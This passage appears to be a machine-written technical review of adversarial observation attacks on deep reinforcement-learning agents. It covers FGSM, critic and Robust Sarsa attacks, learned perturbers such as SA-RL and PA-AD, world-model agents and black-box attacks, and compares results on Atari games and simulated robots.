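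A recent comparison was less favourable to timed attacks. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked a DQN agent that normally scored 356 on Breakout. FGSM reduced its score to 34 and a strategically timed attack reduced it to 58, a difference they attribute to the difficulty of identifying the critical frames. When the attacker had to compute perturbations on a substitute policy, the timed attack did more damage, reducing the score to 68, compared with 118 under FGSM. Skipping frames should not make a perturbation transfer better, so the two attacks probably differed in more than their timing.

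Lin and colleagues also used perturbations to steer the victim towards a chosen state, in what they called an enchanting attack. They trained a model to predict future frames from a sequence of actions. At each step, the attacker sampled 2,000 action sequences, kept the 400 whose predicted outcome was closest to the target, and refined the plan from those. The attacker then perturbed the current frame so that the victim would take the first planned action, and planned again from the next frame. When the target was less than 40 steps away, the victim ended up close to it more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. The attack was weaker on Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the model's predictions were less accurate.

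### Agents trained with PPO

None of these 2017 experiments included PPO, which came out a few months later. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked PPO agents on four Atari games and averaged each result over five episodes. They measured perturbations with the L2 norm and set a separate limit on their size for each game.

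| Game | ε | No attack | Random noise | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.001 | 20.6 | 20.7 | −18.5 |
| Q\*bert | 0.002 | 16,999 | 16,275 | 331 |
| Beam Rider | 0.008 | 1,873 | 1,788 | 526 |
| Space Invaders | 0.014 | 952 | 769 | 209 |

In Pong, the agent went from winning almost every point to losing by an average of 18.5 points per game. In Q\*bert, its score fell by 98%. Random noise was nearly harmless in both games, so the damage came from the direction of the perturbation.

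Qiaoben and colleagues used a different loss from Huang and colleagues. Their attack maximised the difference between the victim's action probabilities on the clean and perturbed frames, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Using ten steps of PGD instead of the single step made little difference in these two games. The Pong score fell slightly further, to −19.0, and the Q\*bert score was 340.

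Qiaoben and colleagues also tested DQN agents and agents trained with A2C, a version of A3C whose parallel copies update together. With FGSM on Huang and colleagues' loss, the Pong scores fell to −20.6 for DQN at ε = 0.004 and to −21.0 for A2C at ε = 0.008. The agents can't be ranked because their budgets differed, but the results don't suggest that PPO is safer, since its agent collapsed at a quarter of the DQN agent's budget. Noise alone did more harm to the DQN agents in two games, reducing their score from 509 to 217 on Space Invaders and from 2,252 to 976 on Beam Rider, so some of the damage in those games reflects sensitivity to any disturbance.

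He and colleagues compared four training algorithms on Breakout, with ten runs for each result. They also used an L2 budget to limit the size of the perturbations. In the transfer test, the attacker computed the perturbations on a substitute policy.

| Victim trained with | No attack | FGSM with the victim's gradients | FGSM with a substitute's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 356 | 34 | 118 |
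| A3C | 385 | 35 | 120 |
| TRPO | 416 | 35 | 128 |
| PPO | 427 | 41 | 130 |

FGSM removed between 90% and 92% of every agent's score when it used the victim's own gradients, and between 67% and 70% when it used a substitute's. Unlike in the 2017 results, DQN was no more fragile than the other algorithms, but an attack this strong could hide differences that appear at smaller perturbation budgets. He and colleagues describe their FGSM as using gradients over "multiple steps", so it may be stronger than the one-step method.

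### How the victim's skill affects the damage

Lin and colleagues found DQN agents more vulnerable than A3C agents in every game except Pong. Since A3C usually plays Atari games better than DQN, they suggested that stronger agents may be more robust. This comparison does not separate the effect of skill from that of the training algorithm. Their Pong result also conflicts with that of Huang and colleagues, who found DQN more fragile than A3C in that game.

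*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023) tested FGSM on agents that commanded an armoured force in two custom scenarios in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agents observed a map of 256 by 256 pixels and 287 numbers describing the units and the score. Over 100 episodes per setting, FGSM with ε of 0.05 or 0.08 sharply reduced the median reward of most agents. In one scenario, the attack made the agent send troops to parts of the map with no enemies. The aircraft the agent needed to win finished with an average of 2% of their health.

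An A3C agent in that scenario seemed to resist the attack, but it also earned much less than the PPO agent without an attack. To find out whether the algorithm or the poor play was responsible, Dabholkar and colleagues trained another PPO agent, stopped when it earned about as much as the A3C agent, and found that it resisted the attack to a similar degree. They then sampled 10,000 points within the budget around one observation, and both weak agents' predictions hardly changed. This suggests that the attack had little effect because the agents' actions barely depended on what they observed.

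Such an agent already performs badly without an attack, so it is not safe in any useful sense. The result also complicates comparisons between algorithms, because if one produces weaker players, their smaller losses under attack may reflect poor training rather than robustness.

### Agents that act from memory

The DQN agents that Huang and colleagues attacked choose each action based on the last four frames. Some newer agents, such as those in the Dreamer family, use a *world model*, a network that learns to predict how the environment will change. Dreamer agents compress each image and combine it with a latent state, a set of numbers that summarises what the agent has seen and done so far. They choose actions from this state and train their policy on trajectories that the model predicts. The latent state could make an attack worse, because a false observation may affect later decisions,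 but it could also help the agent, because later clean frames can correct the state.

The benchmark *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, June 2026) tested four Dreamer-style agents on 20 simulated control tasks. Ten were robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, such as closing a window, and ten were from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as walking and balancing a pole. The attacks used either one FGSM step or ten PGD steps under an L∞ budget.

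Each agent's result is the area under its curve of score against perturbation budget, scaled so that 1 means a perfect score at every budget. The most robust agent, R2-Dreamer, scored 0.87 on MetaWorld and 0.82 on the Control Suite under random noise. Under the five gradient attacks, it scored between 0.47 and 0.65 on MetaWorld and between 0.35 and 0.42 on the Control Suite. The gradient-attack figures average one-step and ten-step attacks, and the ten-step attacks were generally stronger, so FGSM alone would probably have done somewhat less damage.

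The five attacks differed in the loss they maximised. The one closest to Huang and colleagues' pushes the agent's action distribution away from the one it produces for the unperturbed observation. It was the most damaging in only 12 of the 80 combinations of agent and task. The attack that lowers the agent's value estimate was the most damaging in 32, and the one that makes its action distribution more random was the most damaging in 28. Attacking a Dreamer agent's value network can change its actions, even though that network does not choose them, because the network that does uses the same latent state.

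Zhang, Tan and colleagues also varied which frames the attacker perturbed, on four Control Suite tasks with budgets of up to 0.12. The table gives R2-Dreamer's scores under random noise and under the attack on its value estimate.

| Frames perturbed | Random noise | Value attack |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| First half of the episode | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.94 | 0.74 |
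| Every second frame | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.96 | 0.94 |

When the attacker perturbed only every sixth frame, the attack did barely more damage than noise, which agrees with Kos and Song's result from perturbing every tenth frame of Pong. Clean frames apparently correct the latent state if enough of them arrive between attacks.

Attacks on the first half of an episode did more harm than attacks on the second half. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute this to errors that persist in the agent's memory. But an early attack can also make a walking robot fall, and an agent without memory would need time to recover from that too.

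Perturbations also transferred between these agents. Zhang, Tan and colleagues used an iterated form of FGSM to compute perturbations on one agent and applied them to the other three, on a task where a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. Averaged over the budgets, perturbations computed on Dreamer-InfoNCE reduced the other agents' scores by about 76%, and those computed on the standard Dreamer reduced them by about 55%. The four agents share most of their design, so this test is closer to Huang and colleagues' test of transfer within one algorithm than to their test of transfer between algorithms.

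These agents are hard to compare with those of 2017 because the attack budgets differ. A budget of 0.04 allows a change of ten grey levels per pixel, 40 times the 0.001 that halved many Atari scores. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, a widely used agent of this family, with a budget of 24/255, or about 0.094. They report that much smaller budgets barely affected it. Even at 0.094, an attack that maximised the change in the action distribution frame by frame lowered the agent's score on a walking task only from 952 to 935. Their own attack, the strongest they tried, reduced it by 26%.

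Wang and colleagues argue that the latent state dilutes perturbations that change sharply from frame to frame. Zhang, Tan and colleagues found much larger drops in performance at similar budgets, on tasks that included the same walking task. The two groups used different versions of Dreamer and different loss functions, and Wang and colleagues allowed the attacker only a few gradient steps per frame. It is therefore unclear how much protection memory provides against a stronger attack.

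## How are the most damaging observation perturbations found?

FGSM changes the victim's current action but doesn't account for later effects, because its loss includes neither rewards nor future frames. An attacker who plans ahead can do more damage within the same perturbation budget. The strongest attackers in published comparisons use reinforcement learning to plan, and are rewarded for reducing the victim's reward.

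### When a good action is worth leaving alone

In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), Sun, Zheng and colleagues call attacks such as FGSM myopic and use a two-step decision problem to prove that these attacks can miss the most damaging perturbation.

A robot comes to a fork. Turning right gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Turning left leads to a ledge, where the correct step gives a reward of 10 and the wrong step gives −10. Without an attack, the robot turns left with probability 0.6 and then takes the correct step with probability 0.8. The expected reward at the ledge is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so turning left is better. Suppose the budget lets the attacker shift each of these two probabilities by up to 0.4.

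| Attack | Probability of turning left | Probability of the correct step | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Make the better action less likely each time | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Best possible | 1.0 | 0.4 | −2.0 |

FGSM makes a left turn less likely because left is the robot's most likely action. This steers the robot away from the ledge, the only place where the attacker could do serious harm. The best attack makes the left turn more likely, then makes the harmful change at the next step, when the robot is at the ledge.

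### The attacker's own decision problem

Zhang and colleagues formalised this planning problem in 2020 as a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of a single-agent task, which consists of states, actions, rewards R, a discount factor γ and the probabilities p(s′|s,a) of reaching each next state s′ after taking action a in state s. The extension adds a set B(s), which contains every observation that the attacker may show the victim in state s. Under an L∞ budget, B(s) contains all observations within ε of the true one.

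When the attacker uses the perturbation function ν, the victim's expected discounted return from state s is

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|ν(s)) Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) · [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)].

The perturbation enters this formula only through the policy π. The most damaging perturber picks the observation ŝ in B(s) that makes the right-hand side as small as possible:

V*(s) = min_(ŝ ∈ B(s)) Σ_a π(a|ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) · [R(s,a,s′) + γV*(s′)].

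Unlike FGSM's loss, this objective includes the future, through the term V*(s′). It also assumes that the attack continues in that future.

Zhang and colleagues prove that for a fixed victim, finding this perturber amounts to solving an ordinary Markov decision process. The attacker is now the agent, and its action is the choice of ŝ. The victim responds to ŝ, the environment moves on, and the attacker receives −r whenever the victim receives r. The new transition probabilities combine the victim's policy with the environment:

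p̂(s′|s,ŝ) = Σ_a π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s,a).

A large penalty for any ŝ outside B(s) keeps the attacker within its budget. The same reduction applies to adversarial policies.

The standard theory of such processes implies that a best perturber exists and that the same one is best from every starting state. It needs no randomness or memory, because the current state is enough to determine the best perturbation. These results assume that the victim also acts without memory.

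In a very small problem, the attacker can find the best perturber exactly. It starts with any guess for V* and applies the formula repeatedly, which multiplies the largest error by at most γ each time. Zhang and colleagues did this for a task with three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving earns a point in state 1, and staying earns a point in states 2 and 3. The best policy earns a point at every step, for a discounted total of 100 when γ is 0.99. The attacker may show the agent any of the three states. If it shows state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3, the agent always picks the wrong action and earns nothing.

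This agent's policy fits in a three-row table, so the sensitivity of neural networks does not cause its failure. Any policy that relies on its observations can fail if they are wrong in a harmful enough way.

For an Atari game or a simulated robot, nobody can list all the states, and the attacker usually doesn't know p. Attackers have therefore either minimised a substitute for V* separately at each step, which takes less computation, or trained a perturber on the full problem.

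### Lowering a Q-value

A Q-value already estimates future return, which makes it a natural substitute. In reinforcement learning, a network that estimates how good states or actions are is called a critic. The *critic attack* looks for the observation that leads the victim to the action with the lowest Q-value:

minimise Q(s, π(ŝ)) over ŝ in B(s).

Q is evaluated at the true state s and the action the victim chooses from the false observation ŝ, because that action takes effect in s. The attacker runs PGD on this objective, following the gradient through Q and then through the policy.

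Pattanaik and colleagues published an earlier version of this attack in 2018, and Zhang and colleagues corrected an error in it. The earlier version followed the gradient of Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), which uses the false observation ŝ both as the state being evaluated and as the policy's input. Part of that gradient points towards observations that look like bad situations, regardless of the victim's action. Only the part that runs through the victim's action helps the attacker.

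The critic attack also has a subtler weakness. A critic trained on the victim's normal play estimates the return the victim would get if nobody interfered with it afterwards. At the fork, turning left has a Q-value of 6 and turning right a Q-value of 2, so the critic attack, like FGSM, pushes the robot to the right. The Q-value of 6 is correct for an unattacked robot, but turning left is worth −2 when the attacker is also active at the ledge.

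The attack also depends on how accurate the critic is. If the Q-network is still inaccurate after training, its gradient may point the attacker in a useless direction.

### Why a PPO agent's value network misleads the attacker

PPO's value network gives only V(s), so the attacker can't use it to evaluate a particular action. Attackers adapted the critic attack by searching for the observation ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ). Zhang and colleagues explain that this minimizes the wrong quantity, because V(ŝ) is the value of being in the state that ŝ depicts, which isn't the state the victim is in.

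When a walking robot is upright and stable, the observation with the lowest value may be one in which it seems to be tipping forward. A robot shown that observation will correct for the tipping. This correction may do little harm to an upright robot, and the attacker's objective doesn't measure how much harm it does.

Zhang and colleagues tested this attack on three PPO-trained robots. On Walker2d, it lowered the average return only from 4,620 to 4,589, while random noise lowered it to 4,480. The Humanoid's return was slightly higher under the attack (5,495) than without it (5,271). Only the one-legged Hopper had a large drop, from 3,168 to 1,799.

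Attacks on the value estimate worked better against the Dreamer agents, whose value and policy networks share a latent state. Zhang and colleagues' PPO agents had separate policy and value networks.

### Robust Sarsa: a Q-function made for the attack

The attacker can learn the missing Q-function. This is fairly easy when the victim is frozen, because the attacker only has to estimate the value of one policy. Zhang and colleagues ran the victim, recorded what happened, and trained a Q-network on the records with Sarsa, an older algorithm named after the five items in each record: state, action, reward, next state and next action.

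Their *Robust Sarsa* attack trains the network to minimise

Σ_i [r_i + γQ(s′_i, a′_i) − Q(s_i, a_i)]² + λ Σ_i max_(â near a_i) [Q(s_i, â) − Q(s_i, a_i)]².

The first sum is the ordinary Sarsa loss, which trains each Q-value to match the reward received plus the discounted Q-value of the next state and action. The second sum penalises the network if a slight change of action produces a large change in Q. The maximum in the second sum is hard to compute exactly, so Zhang and colleagues minimise an upper bound on it.

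The penalty matters because the attacker's Q-network has adversarial examples of its own. It may assign a very low value to a harmless action close to the victim's usual one. A gradient search would find this false minimum and steer the victim towards that action, which would do the victim no harm. A smoother Q-function has fewer such minima.

Zhang and colleagues ran the attack with and without the penalty against the same three PPO agents.

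| Robot | No attack | Sarsa without the penalty | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,757 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 2,225 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 716 | 1,036 |

The penalty made a large difference on Hopper and Walker2d but weakened the attack on Humanoid. Zhang and colleagues tried several values of λ for each victim and kept the most damaging value.

Learning the Q-function requires only watching the victim play, but the attack itself still needs the victim's gradients to find the change to the observation that will produce the bad action. It also relies on the critic attack's assumption that the victim acts normally afterwards.

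### Changing the action as much as possible

The *maximal action difference* attack does without a critic. It has the objective that Qiaoben and colleagues later used on Atari games:

maximise KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ) ) over ŝ in B(s).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For a robot whose actions follow a Gaussian with mean μ and a fixed covariance matrix Σ, the divergence is

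½ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ)).

This is the squared change in the mean action, in which a joint with little random variation counts for more.

Zhang and colleagues motivate the attack with a bound showing that perturbations that barely change the victim's actions can't reduce its reward much. However, a large change in action can also be harmless. Their Walker2d agent still scored 4,469 under this attack, close to its normal 4,620. The Hopper agent fell to 1,505 and the Humanoid agent to 1,140.

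A gradient search on the KL objective can't start from the clean observation. The divergence there is at its minimum, zero, where the gradient of a smooth function is also zero. Huang and colleagues' loss, −log π(a*|x), doesn't have this problem because the clean observation is usually not a minimum.

For example, suppose the mean force on a single joint is μ(x) = 2x with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker shifts the reading x by δ. The divergence is ½(2δ)² = 2δ², and its gradient is 4δ. At δ = 0, the gradient is zero, so a sign step leaves the reading unchanged. If noise first shifts the reading by δ = 0.001, the gradient becomes 0.004. Under an L∞ budget, only the gradient's sign matters, so the next step is full size in the positive direction.

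Zhang and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to the gradient at every step. The noise moves the search away from the clean observation and can move it out of shallow local optima. It also affects where the search ends. In the one-joint example, noise of −0.001 would have sent the reading to the opposite edge of the budget. Moving the reading to either edge changes the force by the same amount in that example, but for a real network one direction may change the action far more than the other.

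Zhang and colleagues also combined the two attacks by optimising a weighted sum of their objectives. The combination was the most damaging attack on Hopper, at 734, and on Humanoid, at 884. On Walker2d, Robust Sarsa alone was slightly more damaging.

### SA-RL: learning the perturbation itself

Since the attacker's problem is an ordinary decision process, any reinforcement-learning algorithm can be applied to it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, did this with PPO. Sun and colleagues later named the method SA-RL, and it was the first learned perturber to follow the 2020 theory directly. Each step of training works as follows:

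1. The perturber network receives the true observation s and outputs a change Δ, with one number for every number in s.
2. The attacker adds Δ to s and clips the result to the budget.
3. The victim acts on the clipped observation, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state s′.
4. The attacker records s, Δ, −r and s′.

After each batch of steps, PPO updates the perturber. The attacker never uses the victim's weights or gradients.

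Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe this attack. The decision process has an optimal solution, but a neural network trained for a limited time may not find it.

They illustrated the exact version of the attack on a small grid with one target and several traps. The agent knows the best move from every cell, but the attacker may shift the agent's apparent position by one cell up, down, left or right. The best attack makes the agent walk into a trap repeatedly and never reach the target. As in the three-state example, the policy doesn't use a neural network.

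On simulated robots, SA-RL made the victims fail in a different way from earlier attacks. Under Robust Sarsa, the Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah more or less stopped moving and earned a positive return less than a tenth of normal. Under SA-RL, they ran backwards and earned returns of −872 and −660. A robot can stop after a few bad actions, but running backwards takes a long series of coordinated ones, which fits an attacker that learns from total reward.

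### PA-AD: choosing a target, then computing the pixels

SA-RL's perturber has to output as many numbers as the victim observes. That is manageable for a robot with 17 readings, but an Atari observation has 28,224 numbers. The perturber must learn by trial and error how to set all of them, and nearly all combinations don't help the attack.

Sun and colleagues observed that a perturbation affects the victim's return only through the actions it causes, so two pixel patterns that cause the same actions do the same harm. An attacker with the victim's weights can therefore split the problem in two. In their method, Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD), a learned *director* selects how the victim's action should change, and an *actor* computes a perturbation that produces the change. The actor is a gradient calculation on the victim, not a trained network.

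Against a DQN, the director names one target action â. The actor then looks for the observation that makes the target win by the widest margin:

maximise π(â|ŝ) − max_(a ≠ â) π(a|ŝ) over ŝ in B(s),

where π is the softmax of the Q-values. Sun and colleagues solve this approximately with a single FGSM step towards the target. If the budget is too small to produce the target action, the victim does something else, and the director learns from the resulting reward which targets are worth naming.

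Against a victim that samples its actions, the director outputs a direction in which to push the action probabilities. The direction has one number per action, and the numbers sum to zero because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The actor then pushes as far as the budget allows in that direction. Sun and colleagues' implementation maximises

‖π(·|ŝ) − π(·|s)‖ + λ · cos( π(·|ŝ) − π(·|s), â ).

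The first term rewards a large change and the second rewards a change in the direction â. The attack uses λ = 1. In Pong, values between 0.2 and 5 all left the victim with a score between −18 and −20. For a robot with continuous actions, the director selects a target action and the actor brings the victim's action as close to it as possible.

Sun and colleagues prove that the attacker loses nothing by pushing as far as possible. If two policies differ in a single state, the victim's value rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant along the line between them. When a small push in some direction lowers the victim's value, a larger push in the same direction lowers it at least as much. At least one best attack therefore lies at the limit of the budget, and the director only has to find the direction. In theory, a director that solves its problem perfectly produces the most damaging perturbations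 available, but in practice both the director's training and the actor's single gradient step are approximate.

The split makes the learning problem much smaller.

| Victim | SA-RL must choose | PA-AD's director must choose |
|---|---|---|
| DQN on Atari | 28,224 numbers | One of at most 18 actions |
| A2C on Atari | 28,224 numbers | At most 18 numbers |
| Ant | 111 numbers | 8 numbers |
| HalfCheetah or Walker2d | 17 numbers | 6 numbers |
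| Hopper | 11 numbers | 3 numbers |

Both methods still need the full observation as input, but they output less, so they have fewer alternatives to explore.

### The attacks compared on Atari

Sun and colleagues ran the attacks against the same undefended DQN and A2C agents, under an L∞ budget, and averaged each result over 1,000 episodes. They trained SA-RL and PA-AD for the same number of steps. The FGSM column reports results for the attack with Huang and colleagues' loss.

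| Victim and game | ε | No attack | Noise | FGSM | Action difference | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 5,718 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | 20 | −4 | 18 | 20 | −13 |
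| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 355 | 86 | 304 | 353 | 44 |
| A2C, Seaquest | 0.005 | 1,752 | 1,752 | 356 | 46 | 1,752 | 4 |
| A2C, RoadRunner | 0.002 | 34,367 | 35,851 | 9,198 | 31,856 | 36,550 | 2,773 |

PA-AD did the most damage in all eight rows and in the five other pairings Sun and colleagues tried. In DQN Pong, it lowered the score from perfect to the worst possible with a budget of 0.0002, about a twentieth of one grey level. FGSM and PA-AD both take one gradient step per frame, so PA-AD's advantage must come mainly from its choice of target.

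SA-RL, which in theory solves the same problem as PA-AD, did barely more damage than random noise. Training ended before its perturber learned a useful pattern among the 28,224 numbers. A bigger perturbation budget helped SA-RL only a little. Against an undefended A2C agent that normally scored 1,228 on BankHeist, SA-RL reduced the score to 1,132 with a budget of 1/255 and to 928 with 3/255. PA-AD reduced it to 436 and 284 with the same budgets.

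The critic attack, which isn't in the table, was weaker than FGSM in six of the seven DQN games. In Pong, for example, the victim still scored 14 points under the critic attack. The exception was RoadRunner, where the critic attack lowered the score to 5,765. The critic attack tries to make the victim choose the action with the lowest Q-value, which may often be impossible with such small budgets, whereas FGSM succeeds if the victim switches to any other action.

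PA-AD's lead over simpler methods was sometimes narrow. A ten-step version of FGSM with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, left a DQN agent with a score of 2,337 in Seaquest and an A2C agent with −11 in Pong. Larger perturbation budgets can also make planning unnecessary. With ε at 1/255, Zhang and colleagues used ten steps of plain PGD to reduce a DQN agent's score from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 34 to 0 in Freeway, the lowest possible scores in both games.

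### The attacks compared on robots

The second comparison uses PPO-trained robots that always take their mean action. Sun and colleagues attacked the victims from the 2021 SA-RL experiments with the same budgets and averaged the results over 50 episodes. FGSM isn't in the table because its loss requires discrete actions.

| Robot | ε | No attack | Noise | Action difference | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
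|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The attacks rank in almost the same order for every robot. Changing the action as much as possible does more harm than noise, aiming for a low Q-value does even more, and both learned perturbers do more harm than any step-by-step method. This supports the argument from the fork that much of the possible damage comes from planning.

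HalfCheetah is the only robot on which SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD. It has only 17 readings to perturb, which is few enough for SA-RL to learn an effective attack, and PA-AD's shortcut saves less. The shortcut may also limit PA-AD, because it can only use perturbations that its single gradient step produces, while SA-RL can learn any perturbation within the budget. On the Ant, which has 111 readings, PA-AD did far more damage than SA-RL.

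Each figure for a learned perturber comes from the strongest attacker found in a search. Sun and colleagues trained 50 PA-AD attackers and reported the strongest, and Zhang and colleagues reported the lowest victim return that SA-RL achieved over a range of settings. Reporting the strongest attacker is the right choice for estimating the worst case, but an attacker from a typical training run would do less damage.

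The victim agents vary too. Under random noise, the Walker2d agent in this table fell to 3,007, while the one in the 2020 experiments, trained with the same algorithm and attacked with the same budget, still scored 4,480. A result for one PPO agent may therefore be a poor guide to how another will perform, even on the same task.

### What a learned perturber costs

Unlike FGSM, which needs no training, a learned perturber needs roughly as much experience as its victim did. Sun and colleagues trained their DQN victims for 6 million frames and the attackers for 5 million, and trained both the A2C victims and their attackers for 10 million. The robot attackers took less compute. On one graphics card, PA-AD took about an hour and a half for Walker2d and 3.8 hours for Ant, while SA-RL took 1.9 and 4.9 hours.

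Training an attacker can also fail without any obvious sign. Sun and colleagues trained both attackers on Walker2d with 216 combinations of settings, such as learning rates. Most SA-RL runs hardly damaged the victim, leaving it with a return between 4,000 and 4,500. Only one SA-RL run brought the return below 2,000, compared with about a fifth of the PA-AD runs. Someone who tested this victim with a single SA-RL run would probably have concluded that it was robust.

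PA-AD starts out stronger than SA-RL because its actor makes large changes to the victim's actions from the first episode, before the director has learned anything. At that stage it works much like the action-difference attack, while an untrained SA-RL perturber produces little more than noise. But PA-AD needs the victim's weights, so it suits developers testing their own agent better than outsiders. Sun and colleagues used it to lower the scores of several agents trained to resist earlier attacks.

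### A perturber that remembers

SA-RL and PA-AD choose each perturbation from the current observation alone. In February 2026, He and colleagues proposed the Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT), an attack that also uses earlier observations and perturbations. It processes several lengths of recent history at once. The shorter ones are meant to help it change the victim's next action, and the longer ones to keep successive perturbations working towards the same goal.

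AAT trains a transformer on recorded attacks. The attacker first collects episodes in which it perturbed the victim by some simple method, such as random noise or FGSM. It then estimates each perturbation's *advantage*, or how much more damage it did than is usual in that state. The transformer takes this advantage as an extra input and learns to produce perturbations that lead the victim to the recorded actions. During an attack, a second network predicts a high advantage for the current state, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match. The attacker can thus learn from mediocre recordings by picking out the moments when the perturbations worked well.

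He and colleagues tested AAT on Atari games, the DeepMind Control Suite and a football simulation. They report about a 3% improvement over the existing attack that learns from reward. AAT produces each perturbation in a single forward pass, without computing gradients on the victim. Because they used an L2 budget, their scores can't be compared with those of Sun and colleagues.

The small gain fits the theory. Against a victim without memory, the best perturbation depends only on the current state, so a perturber with memory can't beat the best one without it. Memory can still make a good perturber easier to learn, and it can help when the observation leaves out part of the state, as four frames of an Atari game sometimes do. The theorem doesn't apply to victims with memory, such as Dreamer agents, and an attacker might gain more against them by planning a sequence of perturbations.

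## What if the attacker lacks gradients or cannot edit the network's input?

The smallest perturbations that defeat Atari agents work only if the attacker can write directly to the network's input. An attacker without that access needs larger changes, and one without gradients needs a substitute for the victim's network. In experiments under either restriction, attacks still greatly reduced the agents' performance.

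### Changes smaller than a grey level

One grey level is about 0.0039 on the network's brightness scale. If the agent's software rounds the image to whole grey levels after the attack, any change of less than half a level disappears. Rounding would erase the L∞ perturbations of 0.001 in Huang and colleagues' tests and those of 0.0002 that Sun and colleagues used in Pong.

These attacks therefore have to act inside the agent's own program, after the software has converted the frame to decimals. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that someone who can rewrite the agent's memory doesn't need adversarial perturbations to ruin its play. Results at tiny perturbation budgets measure how sensitive a network is, but they are a poor guide to what an attacker outside the program could do.

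Rounding doesn't stop every attack. It wouldn't remove the false ball that Huang and colleagues' L1 attack drew in Pong. Sun and colleagues used a budget of 0.002 against one A2C agent. That is 0.51 of a grey level, so rounding would enlarge the change to a full level instead of removing it.

### One frame in four inputs

A standard Atari agent acts on the last four frames, so each frame appears in four successive inputs. An attack that computes a new perturbation for every input can perturb the same frame in four different ways. To do this, the attacker has to change frames that the agent has already stored.

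In *CopyCAT*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) consider it too strong to assume that an attacker can edit the network's input directly. Their attacker can read the victim's weights but can change each frame only once, as it arrives. Before the game, the attacker uses 10,000 recorded frames to compute one fixed pattern for each action. Adding the pattern for "left" to the newest frame should make the victim move left, whatever the frame shows.

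They tested this control by making DQN agents copy a better player on Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid. The patterns produced the chosen action more than 99% of the time, and the victims' scores rose to the better player's level. FGSM, restricted to the newest frame, produced the chosen action at most about 75% of the time on Space Invaders and never matched the better player's score. Consistent control required a perturbation budget of about 0.04, or ten grey levels.

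Tekgul and colleagues added the same pattern to every frame of the game. They computed it from one recorded episode and the victim's weights, and tested it on DQN, PPO and A2C agents. It worked well at perturbation budgets of about 0.006 and above. At 0.01, or two and a half grey levels, it reduced a DQN agent's score from 21 to −19.8 in Pong and from 34 to 4 in Freeway. FGSM did slightly better at this budget, reducing the scores to −21 and 0, but it had to rewrite frames stored in the agent's memory.

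FGSM took 1.3 milliseconds per input against the DQN agent in Pong, and about 16 milliseconds were available between frames, so speed was not its main obstacle.

Agents with a recurrent memory raise a similar problem, because the attacker may be able to change the camera image but not the memory. Wang and colleagues tested Dreamer agents under this limit. Their attacker had the victim's gradients but could change only the incoming image's pixel values, on the 0-to-255 scale, and had to finish before the next step.

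### What replaces the gradients

An attacker who can query the victim can try many changes and keep those that alter its action probabilities most. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) used this method against four policies on six Atari games. In Breakout, changing 0.01% of the input significantly degraded every policy. On a standard Atari input, that is about three numbers out of 28,224. However, the attacker must test many versions of the current frame before the game moves on, which Tekgul and colleagues consider unrealistic against a live system. SA-RL also works without the victim's gradients, but it learns by attacking the victim over many episodes.

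The attacker can instead compute gradients on a surrogate, a policy it owns and expects to react like the victim. Perturbations transfer between Atari policies trained separately on the same game, and a surrogate trained to copy the victim may be a closer match. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an attack in which the attacker trains the surrogate by imitation and needs access to the original training environment.

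### Attacking a controller from recordings

In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker that never sees the victim's weights or gradients and never queries the victim. It has 20 recorded episodes of a controller behaving safely and a simulator of the same task. During the attack, it can read the true observation and change each number in it by up to ε.

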